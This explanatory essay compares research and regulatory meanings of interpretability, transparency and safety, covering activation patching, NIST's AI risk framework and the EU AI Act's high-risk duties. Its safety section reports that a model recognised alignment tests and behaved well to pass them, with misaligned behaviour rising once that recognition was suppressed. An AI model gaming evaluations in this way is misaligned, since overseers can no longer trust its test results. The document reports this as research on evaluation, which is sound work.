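# How compliance documents define interpretability, transparency and safety

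## What the three words mean in research, and how a document gives them force

AI researchers, lawmakers and companies often mean different things by interpretability, transparency and safety. Researchers mostly use the words for properties of a model, namely what it computes on the way to an answer, whether people can see that computation, and whether the model will cause harm. In laws, technical standards, purchasing rules and companies' safety policies, the same words often refer to duties, which a company can frequently meet with documents, logs, notices and test results.

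A researcher and a compliance officer at one company could both truthfully call its language model interpretable, yet offer different evidence. The researcher could show a plot from an experiment in which overwriting one set of numbers partway through the model's computation changes its answer about the Colosseum from "Rome" to "Paris". The officer could show the records kept for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the standard requires records of the type of algorithm and of how the organisation trained, evaluated and refined the model. The plot would include nothing about training or testing, and even complete records would not explain how the model gets from "Colosseum" to "Rome".

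### Interpretability

Researchers also started without one agreed meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine-learning literature and found papers that called their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term.

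Lipton argued that demand for interpretability arises when a good test score isn't enough to show that a model is suitable for its intended use. For example, a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The estimate was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

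Lipton used "transparency" to mean understanding how a model works, and distinguished three kinds by what a person understands. A model is simulatable if someone could take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning, as when a branch of a decision tree represents "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency is about understanding the training procedure, for instance being able to prove that it will settle on a single solution. A model can have one of these properties without another. Linear models, the textbook example of interpretable models, have algorithmic transparency, but nobody can simulate one with enough inputs.

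A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output, produced after the fact, that need not match the model's actual computation. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. Lipton warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Another method trains a second model to imitate human explanations, and the results can sound plausible whatever the first model did. People explain their own decisions in a similar way, and Lipton noted that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in college admissions has often disguised discrimination. The European Union was then preparing a right to explanation for people affected by algorithmic decisions. Lipton considered it an open question what form such an explanation would take and how anyone could prove it correct "and not merely appeasing".

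The term mechanistic interpretability also came out of distrust of saliency maps. Chris Olah, then publishing with a group of researchers at OpenAI, coined it in 2020 for work that instead explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, by studying its weights (its learned parameters) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives this history and traces the first explicit definition to a 2021 paper that compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In the strict sense it describes, a mechanistic claim has to be causal, so it is not enough to find an internal number that goes up whenever the input mentions Paris.

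### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is a popular way to test such a causal claim. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation at that layer and position. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every possible next token.

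Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain the technique to non-experts with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out much the same procedure:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt. It answers "Rome".
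3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.
4. Compare the new answer with the answer from step 2.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions, to map where the swap matters.

To put a number on step 4, researchers can take *F*, the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", and compute

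effect of the patch = *F*(patched run) − *F*(unpatched Colosseum run).

Suppose "Rome" leads by 4 before the patch and "Paris" leads by 3 after it. The effect is the change in the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", which is 3 − (−4) = 7. An effect near zero suggests that the information that decides the answer is elsewhere.

In the *PatchLens* demonstration, which uses a slightly longer Colosseum prompt, copying the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" is enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The same tool can also translate that activation into words with a method called the logit lens, which ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This ranking shows what information is present at that point in the network, and the swap shows that the model can use that information to produce the answer.

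"The activation at this layer and this word carries what decides between Paris and Rome" is therefore a claim about mechanism. It specifies a place in the network and a behaviour, and the experiment could have refuted it. It is also narrow, because the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model stores the language of the prompt, but would reveal little about landmarks.

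Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. In this one, one component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron combines the two words and outputs "Prize". The sufficiency test finds only the neuron, since restoring the copying component alone still leaves "Peace" corrupted. The necessity test finds both components and both input words, so a researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would miss most of the circuit. Real findings can also conflict. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and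 colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory accounts of one behaviour.

### How researchers' own usage moved

Much of what researchers now call mechanistic interpretability, or "mech interp", makes no claim of this kind. Saphra and Wiegreffe found the term used to mean causal explanation, any inspection of a model's internals, anything published by one particular community, or interpretability research in general. They call this semantic drift, a shift in a word's meaning as it passes between communities.

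Workshops on mechanistic interpretability have described the subject more broadly each year. In 2024 the organisers described it as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms", in a passage quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe. The call for papers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) was open to anything that helps people use networks' internal states to understand them. For the 2026 edition, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno described the subject in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* as "the study of how neural networks function".

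In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that complete reverse-engineering was no longer its main goal, citing disappointing progress by itself and others. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defines the field as using a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour, and the team explains in a footnote that it deliberately chose a definition broader than reverse-engineering. The team now also works on understanding models without using their internals, and on using internals for purposes other than explanation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *what did scheming and mech interp mean pre 2023*, tells newcomers that what used to be called "mech interp" is now called "ambitious mech interp", and that "mech interp" now refers to what used to be called "transparency techniques".

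Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still reserve the term for explanations that are causal and falsifiable. The essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* describes a field divided between pragmatic and ambitious camps, with no agreed definition of success. This makes it harder to argue that regulators have redefined interpretability, since the word already had several meanings in research in 2016, and the field's most technical branch loosened its own definition within about five years.

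### Transparency, of a model and of a developer

Transparency in a model means roughly what Lipton meant by it, the opposite of a black box, but researchers also use the word much more broadly. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) divides transparency by stage. Upstream transparency is openness about inputs and decisions before training. Model-level transparency includes interpretability research, as well as system cards and model cards, which are developers' published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Downstream transparency includes telling people that they are dealing with AI. Only model-level transparency concerns a model's internal computation, and a system card doesn't have to cover that.

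For a developer, transparency means disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) calls transparency "a nebulous concept" and measures it with 100 indicators, each with notes on what a company would have to disclose to satisfy it. The indicators cover topics such as data sources, computing power, risk evaluations and usage policies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The two averages are not directly comparable because the team had revised the indicators and added companies, but most companies that it scored in both years also lost points. Since the index measures what a company publishes, a developer could score well even if nobody, including the developer, knows how its model computes an answer.

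Researchers, too, thus use "transparency" to mean disclosure. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of the index, in 2023, informed the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. In this case at least, regulators seem to have borrowed a meaning that researchers had already worked out.

Researchers do have a standard that disclosure can fail to meet. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) uses Heald's 2012 distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is only nominal if people cannot understand or use the information.

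### Safety as absence of harm, alignment and prevention of catastrophe

"Safety" has the loosest definition of the three words. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this if asked, but argue that in practice the field often reserves the word for catastrophic risks from future systems and treats work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. They found no consensus on where the boundary lies.

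*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the property of a system that avoids unintended harm under uncertainty, and ties it to human intent and values. It classifies deliberate attacks under security. The emphasis on intent brings in alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want.

A system can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in another. A hiring model that marks down women does harm without threatening catastrophe. A chatbot that helps a user plan a burglary may be doing exactly what the user intended. So a statement that a model "passed its safety tests" means little unless it specifies which harms the tests covered.

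Even then, a test result can misrepresent the property it is meant to measure. Google DeepMind reports that when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed that recognition by subtracting a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The intervention itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour, but the DeepMind team thought this unlikely.

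*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues from such worries that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. Google DeepMind is less sure that a model's internals are special. The team has had good results from reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and does not consider working with activations inherently rigorous. The Sonnet case does not settle this dispute, but it supports the weaker point that a model can pass a test and still behave in the way the test was meant to catch.

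### How a word becomes a duty

None of these definitions is legally binding. A word's legal force depends on the kind of document it appears in and on how other documents use it.

A statute is the most direct way to give these words force. A legislature orders companies to do something, names an authority to enforce the order and usually sets a penalty. Statutes can still lack detail. The EU AI Act imposes transparency duties on providers and deployers of AI systems, but *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) objects that the Act lacks a structural account of what satisfying those duties means in practice.

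In the EU, harmonised standards are supposed to fill much of that gap. The European Commission requests a technical standard from the European standards bodies. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance by other means. The committee that drafts the standard can therefore strongly influence what the statute's word requires.

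A purchasing clause is a requirement that a government agency or private buyer writes into the terms of sale. A supplier that breaks it risks losing the payment or the contract. The clause reaches only those who want to sell to that buyer, but when the buyer is a national government, that can be most of an industry. A purchasing clause can also give force to a voluntary document, as when a customer makes ISO/IEC 42001 certification a condition of the deal.

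A safe harbour gives a company that follows a named framework a defence against liability or a lighter penalty. Following the framework is voluntary, but lawyers will tend to recommend it, so companies produce whatever the framework accepts as "transparency".

The last route starts with a frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. On its own, the framework is a promise, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, so a developer that breaches its framework can also break the law. This means the developer writes much of the definition that the state enforces.

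### Three questions for any document

Because the drafters differ so much, a document's definitions section is a poor guide to what its words demand. Three questions work better.

A document may require someone to understand a model's internal computation, one decision, a whole product, or the organisation that built it. A duty to explain a refused loan and a duty to publish a training-data summary can both be called "transparency" and yet require completely different evidence.

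Orgad and colleagues note that different audiences need different explanations: a developer can use mechanistic findings, a clinician needs to know which features drove a diagnosis, and a policymaker relies on system-level summaries of fairness or compliance. *Transparency as Answerability* argues that treating transparency as a property of a system in isolation leads to token disclosures that serve no particular purpose. Technical explanations also do not automatically reach a wider public. Lincroft and colleagues compared *PatchLens* with an existing teaching tool in a test with 61 non-experts, and the comparison was inconclusive on how much people had learned.

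The evidence a document accepts is its operational definition of a term, whatever its definitions section says. If a law requires that users be able to understand a system and an inspector accepts an instruction manual as proof, the duty is in practice a documentation duty, meaning an obligation to write down, keep or hand over information. The accepted evidence also determines how much access an outsider needs. Test results require only black-box access (to a model's inputs and outputs), while activation patching requires white-box access (to its weights and activations), which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders.

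Four of the examples above, sorted by these questions, look like this:

| Example | What someone must understand | Who | Accepted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The computation behind one behaviour | Interpretability researchers | A changed output after an intervention on the internals |
| Saliency map | One output | A user or reviewer | A picture of the inputs that mattered |
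| The index of Wan and colleagues | A developer's practices | The public | Disclosures that satisfy the indicators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 records | How an organisation built and tested a model | An auditor | Documents |

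## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. Congress had asked for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. It is voluntary and applies to every kind of AI system in every sector. NIST defines interpretability, transparency and safety in it, and distinguishes interpretability from explainability.

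### Four definitions

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The definitions below come from three of them: "safe", "accountable and transparent", and "explainable and interpretable".

| Word | NIST's definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much information about a system and its outputs is "available to individuals interacting with such a system" | What happened? |
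| Explainability | "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" | How did the system reach its decision? |
| Interpretability | "the meaning of AI systems' output", given what the system is for | Why this decision, and what does it mean to the user? |
| Safe | Does not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment | (none given) |

Under NIST's definitions, mechanistic interpretability research would count as explainability, because circuits and patching experiments are about mechanisms. NIST uses "interpretability" for what an output means to the person who receives it. Atf and Lewis, writing about explanations and trust, use the terms the other way round, with "interpretability" meaning the analysis of a system's underlying reasoning and "explainability" meaning a description of what drove a decision.

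The reversal is only partial, because researchers never settled on one usage. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that people can use it or so that it respects known facts about the subject. She uses "explainable" for a black box with a second model added afterwards to account for it. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, however, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, which is much closer to NIST's meaning. Many computer scientists use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably.

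NIST's definition of "transparency" covers design decisions, training data, the structure of the model, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. Wan and colleagues score roughly the same disclosures in their index. NIST adds that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair.

### Where the definitions came from

NIST refers readers to two of its own reports from 2021. One of them, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), bases the distinction between explainability and interpretability on fuzzy-trace theory, from experimental psychology. The theory holds that people store the same information at several levels of precision at once, from the verbatim level, which keeps the exact details, to the gist, which keeps the basic meaning. It also holds that when people make a decision, they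 prefer the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction.

Broniatowski treats an interpretation as a gist and an explanation as closer to the verbatim level. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

A second example involves software that advises doctors on whether to prescribe antibiotics for a respiratory infection. It uses logistic regression, a simple statistical model that multiplies each symptom by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

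*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Here each *x* is a symptom, such as fever or a cough, and each *b* is a weight. Suppose the model estimates a 5–10% chance of a bacterial infection and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation lists the weights and symptoms and repeats the calculation. The doctor learns from an interpretation that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

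This kind of explanation is easy to give for logistic regression, because a person can follow the whole calculation. Broniatowski acknowledges that deep neural networks are harder to analyse. A reader would learn almost nothing from a list of the billions of multiplications in a large language model's calculation. NIST's definition of explainability, read literally, would therefore require something like mechanistic interpretability for these models.

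Broniatowski starts with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law from the 1970s that aims to protect credit applicants from discrimination. The regulation that implements it requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit and to describe accurately the factors they considered. Lenders were therefore explaining individual decisions decades before anyone used the term "mechanistic interpretability". Broniatowski also cites the EU's data protection law.

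The other report is Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They propose that an explainable system should:

- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes
- do so in a form that the intended audience understands
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

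The requirement of correctness, which Phillips and colleagues call "explanation accuracy", is the closest the two reports come to the concerns of mechanistic interpretability. It rules out plausible explanations unrelated to the system's computation. In practice it may demand less, since an explanation can be about a system's "process", which they take to include documentation and information about data. They also accept that clarity can matter more than accuracy. For example, the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" counts as a suitable explanation even though it omits why forecasters issued the warning, because people need to understand it and act quickly.

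Phillips and colleagues knew the research definitions, since they summarise Lipton's distinction between transparent models and post-hoc explanations, and so did Broniatowski, who quotes Rudin. They seem to have deliberately chosen a vocabulary centred on users, which they took from psychology and consumer law, not from alignment research. That vocabulary hasn't become standard. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) still describe the two concepts as "often conflated", and set out to measure them separately with methods from psychology.

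### From the definition to the evidence

NIST divides risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each with numbered outcomes. Interpretability comes under Measure 2.9, which an organisation achieves when it has "explained, validated, and documented" the model and has interpreted the system's output "within its context". This makes interpretation a task for the organisation's staff rather than a property of the model.

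The framework's online companion, the playbook, lists suggested actions for each outcome. In *Measure*, the chapter that covers Measure 2.9, NIST suggests using inherently explainable models, such as decision trees, "when possible or available". It also suggests that organisations check that their systems produce post-hoc explanations and audit logs, test explanations on users before deployment, record details of the model and its training data, and report error rates for different demographic groups. Organisations set their own standard, since one of the questions for them to answer in their records is what level of explainability or interpretability the system's purpose requires.

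In July 2024 NIST published a generative AI version of the framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile. It lists two actions under Measure 2.9. The first is to document the model, including its architecture, training algorithms, data sources and fine-tuning. The second is to apply explanation methods, of which NIST names five examples, and document the results.

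Three of the five methods can work with black-box access. In counterfactual prompting, a tester changes something in the prompt, such as an applicant's gender, and compares the answers. In occlusion, the tester deletes words to see which deletions change the output. The third method is to train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original.

The other two use information from inside the model. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or passages, and analysing them can show which ones the model treats as similar. Gradient-based attribution estimates how much a slight change in each part of the input would change the model's score for an answer. The basic quantity is the derivative ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ, where *F* is the score and *x*ᵢ is one number in the input's embedding. Computing it requires white-box access.

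A US government document on AI risk has therefore recommended looking at models' internals since 2024. But neither method gives a mechanistic explanation in the strict sense. An analysis of embeddings shows what information is present, but not that the model uses it, and a gradient shows which inputs matter without identifying the components that process them. NIST doesn't list activation patching among its examples, though it introduces them with "such as", so an organisation could include it. An organisation could also do much less, since a similar list of explainable-AI techniques elsewhere in the profile includes word clouds.

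A company that followed these suggestions for a customer-service chatbot would hold:

- a description of the model, its training, its data, its intended use and its known limits
- results from a few explanation methods, such as a chart of the words in a prompt that most affected the reply
- tests of those explanations, with feedback from the people who read them
- audit logs
- error rates for different groups of users
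- a model card that summarises much of the above
- a note on how much explainability the chatbot's purpose requires.

The tests of explanations are the most demanding item. NIST warns that explanations may not accurately summarise complex systems, and suggests testing their fidelity, among other properties. For a surrogate model, fidelity usually means how often it gives the same output as the original. NIST sets no minimum score, and even a perfect score would not establish how the original model produces its outputs.

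An organisation could also skip most of this list. NIST states that the framework's actions are not a checklist and that users may choose among the outcomes. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation should document any characteristic it will not or cannot measure, and in the playbook NIST asks for a justification. A company could apparently write that it has no way to measure its chatbot's explainability, give its reasons, and still follow the framework.

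### What counts as safe

Under Measure 2.6, the corresponding outcome for safety, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is safe, that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. NIST doesn't prescribe the tolerance. Laws and industry rules may influence it, but where no guidelines exist, the organisation defines a reasonable level itself. Two companies could therefore get the same test results for identical systems and disagree about whether the system is safe.

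Most of the evidence NIST suggests comes from ordinary safety engineering. It recommends stress tests, tests under the conditions of past accidents and near misses, real-time monitoring, and rehearsed plans for responding to incidents. For generative AI, it also recommends checking whether the training data contains information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, how the system handles malicious requests, and whether users can get around its safeguards.

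The checks in Measure 2.6 are relevant to whether a system will cause harm, but they don't require anyone to investigate what a model is optimising for. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, could pass most of them. NIST does advise organisations to stop development and deployment when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. But its generative AI profile leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, because NIST limited it to risks for which there was empirical evidence in 2024.

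NIST also uses the word "alignment". One suggested action in the profile is to use interpretability and explainability methods to evaluate a system's decisions and "verify alignment with intended purpose". This could describe an alignment researcher's work, but NIST doesn't specify which methods are sufficient, so a bank could also follow the suggestion by checking that its loan model bases decisions on income and debt.

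### How a voluntary text gains force

State legislators have given companies a legal reason to follow the framework, though NIST itself can't fine anyone for ignoring it. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or a comparable one. The legislature later postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, so a company should check the current text before relying on that defence.

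It's unclear what would count as substantial compliance with a set of optional suggestions. A court might accept a file like the chatbot company's, or it might ask why the company skipped particular actions. Either way, the company's lawyers will want written evidence, which gives the company a reason to favour the parts of the framework that produce documents.

The framework can also take effect through contracts. NIST advises organisations to apply their risk tolerances to other companies' models through purchasing procedures, and to review the suppliers' system cards and model cards. In its playbook, NIST also asks how an organisation will ensure "a level of explainability or interpretability" in third-party AI. A buyer that follows this advice will probably ask its supplier, and can write the answer into the contract. If the buyer lacks white-box access, it will usually have to rely on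 a document for that answer.

Courts and agencies can also use a voluntary text as a measure of reasonable care, even when no statute mentions it. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, which is also voluntary, could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The same could happen to the risk management framework, which has been available for longer.

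### The revision

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST's website still had the 2023 text, with a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST will update the playbook once the new framework is finished.

None of the three deletions concerns the definitions of transparency, explainability, interpretability or safety, but they could still affect the evidence. The suggestion to report error rates by demographic group is an obvious candidate for removal, although the Action Plan does not mention it. In the generative AI profile, NIST justifies the action on interpretability methods and alignment by citing two risks, harmful bias and "information integrity", which includes misinformation. If NIST extended the deletions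 to the profile, it might need another reason for that action. The Texas and Colorado laws, as passed, both refer to the latest version of NIST's text, so NIST could change what a state rewards by revising the text, without a vote in the state's legislature.

NIST seems likely to keep using "transparency" to mean documentation. It is also drafting a proposed standard on how to document datasets and models, and describes the standard's purpose as "transparency between AI stakeholders".

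### The case for defining terms by users' needs

NIST has good reason not to define interpretability in terms of weights and activations. Its framework has to work for rule-based software and decision trees as well as neural networks. Many of those systems have no activations, so a definition based on circuits would be useless to most of the framework's readers. Phillips and colleagues likewise wrote their principles for all AI techniques, not only machine learning.

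Users may also be better off with less detail. In one of Broniatowski's examples, an algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant for a flat. The applicant gains little from seeing the model's coefficients but can act on learning that the problem is a missing rental history. Broniatowski also cites an experiment in which people who saw a simple model with few features predicted no more accurately than others, and may have become worse at correcting the model's mistakes because they had too much information.

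NIST is applying the same reasoning to testing. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a draft method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

The argument works well for the general framework but less well for the generative AI profile. NIST created profiles to adapt general terms to a particular technology, and a profile for generative models could require evidence that would make no sense for a decision tree. Users' needs also differ, and users include auditors, who may need an account of what a frontier model computes to judge whether it is deceiving its testers. NIST's definitions allow for that need, but the organisation under audit decides how much explainability its system requires.

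## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act is a law enforced with fines, so companies cannot choose which of its requirements to follow, as they can with NIST's framework. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. These include AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, but some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

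Companies do not have to meet these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Its stated reason is that the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses with the December 2027 date.

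A provider that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 for private employers might therefore never have to comply, though it isn't obvious whether retraining its model on new data would count as a change of design.

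The amendment also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide which products are high-risk. The term now covers a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Product law uses "safety" in this sense, which is close to NIST's definition of "safe". An unfair hiring tool is instead high-risk because it can harm people's fundamental rights.

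### Technical documentation and logs

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires a provider to write technical documentation before it sells a system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must allow national authorities and notified bodies, which are outside organisations that certify products, to judge whether the system complies with the Act. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form.

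*Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain, and point 2(b) comes closest to interpretability. It requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the goal that the developers built the system to pursue, and "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" probably means the factors that a system takes into account, although a machine-learning researcher could take it to mean every learned weight, and nobody can state the relevance of each weight in a large neural network. Orgad and colleagues worry about the goal a model has learned, which may differ from the one its developers set. A provider could complete this entry honestly without studying the trained model. It could also add more, and researchers have tried filing findings about circuits under Annex IV.

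For recruitment tools, and for most other uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance. It keeps the documentation for ten years and gives it to authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database, with a brief description of its operating logic. Medical devices and other regulated products often go through a notified body, which reads the documentation. As a last resort, the notified body can request access to the trained model, including its parameters. This would be white-box access, but the Act does not specify what the body should look for.

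The 2026 amendment gave regulators another way to examine a model's internals. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office usually supervises the system. The Office may order the company to "provide access to, and explanations relating to" that system. The amendment doesn't define "explanations," so the Office could presumably ask for more than Annex IV requires.

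Under *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs should help the provider and the deployer monitor the system and notice when it presents a risk or has changed substantially. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the match. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what to record, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*.

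*Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers have a similar duty. An investigator could use the logs to establish what a system did and when, which NIST treats as a question of transparency. Providers could in principle log activations too, but Article 12 does not require it.

### Deployers, overseers and affected people

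The Commission's text of *Article 13* contains the Act's main transparency duty for high-risk systems. Providers must make these systems "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to be able to "interpret a system's output" and put it to appropriate use. Here "interpret" applies to the output, so it has roughly the meaning NIST gives it.

As evidence, the provider writes instructions for use for the deployer. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs. The entries about explanation are weaker, because a provider must describe the system's ability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output" only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could presumably omit the entry. But the main duty has no such qualification, so a system whose output made no sense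 to deployers would still break the rule.

Article 14 covers the people whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. The Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable them to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or stop it. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Interpretability research can therefore affect what this requirement involves, because it makes more tools available. But Article 14 applies all of these requirements only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't require a separate document, since the provider describes the oversight measures in the instructions and assesses them in the Annex IV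 documentation.

Under the Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must also consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses in Annex III, but Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic. The deployer has to provide an explanation only when someone asks, and will often have to rely on the provider's instructions to do so.

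The start date of this right is uncertain. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify these uses as high-risk don't start until December 2027. An employer that refused to explain a decision today could argue that its tool isn't legally high-risk yet. The exemption for older systems would strengthen that argument because it applies to the whole Act, including Article 86.

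### What a CV-screening system would leave on file

Suppose a vendor sells a neural network that reads a CV and a job advert and scores the applicant from 0 to 100. The vendor trained it on recruiters' past decisions about whom to interview. A retailer buys it, and its recruiters look only at applicants who score at least 75. The records could look like this, with invented details:

| Record | Likely entries |
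|---|---|
| Logs | Time of each run, job and applicant numbers, model version, score and rank, unreadable files, changes a recruiter made to the ranking |
| Instructions for use | Intended for shop and office jobs; agrees with recruiters in 84% of tests; less accurate for CVs with long career breaks; test results for men, women and age groups; accepted file types; a list of matched skills beside each score; how a recruiter can override the ranking; how to collect the logs |
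| Annex IV documentation | The network's architecture; the origin and labelling of the training CVs; the goal of predicting a recruiter's decision; the main factors, such as skills, job titles and experience; signed and dated test reports, including tests for discrimination; cybersecurity measures; the risk management system; a plan for monitoring the system after sale |

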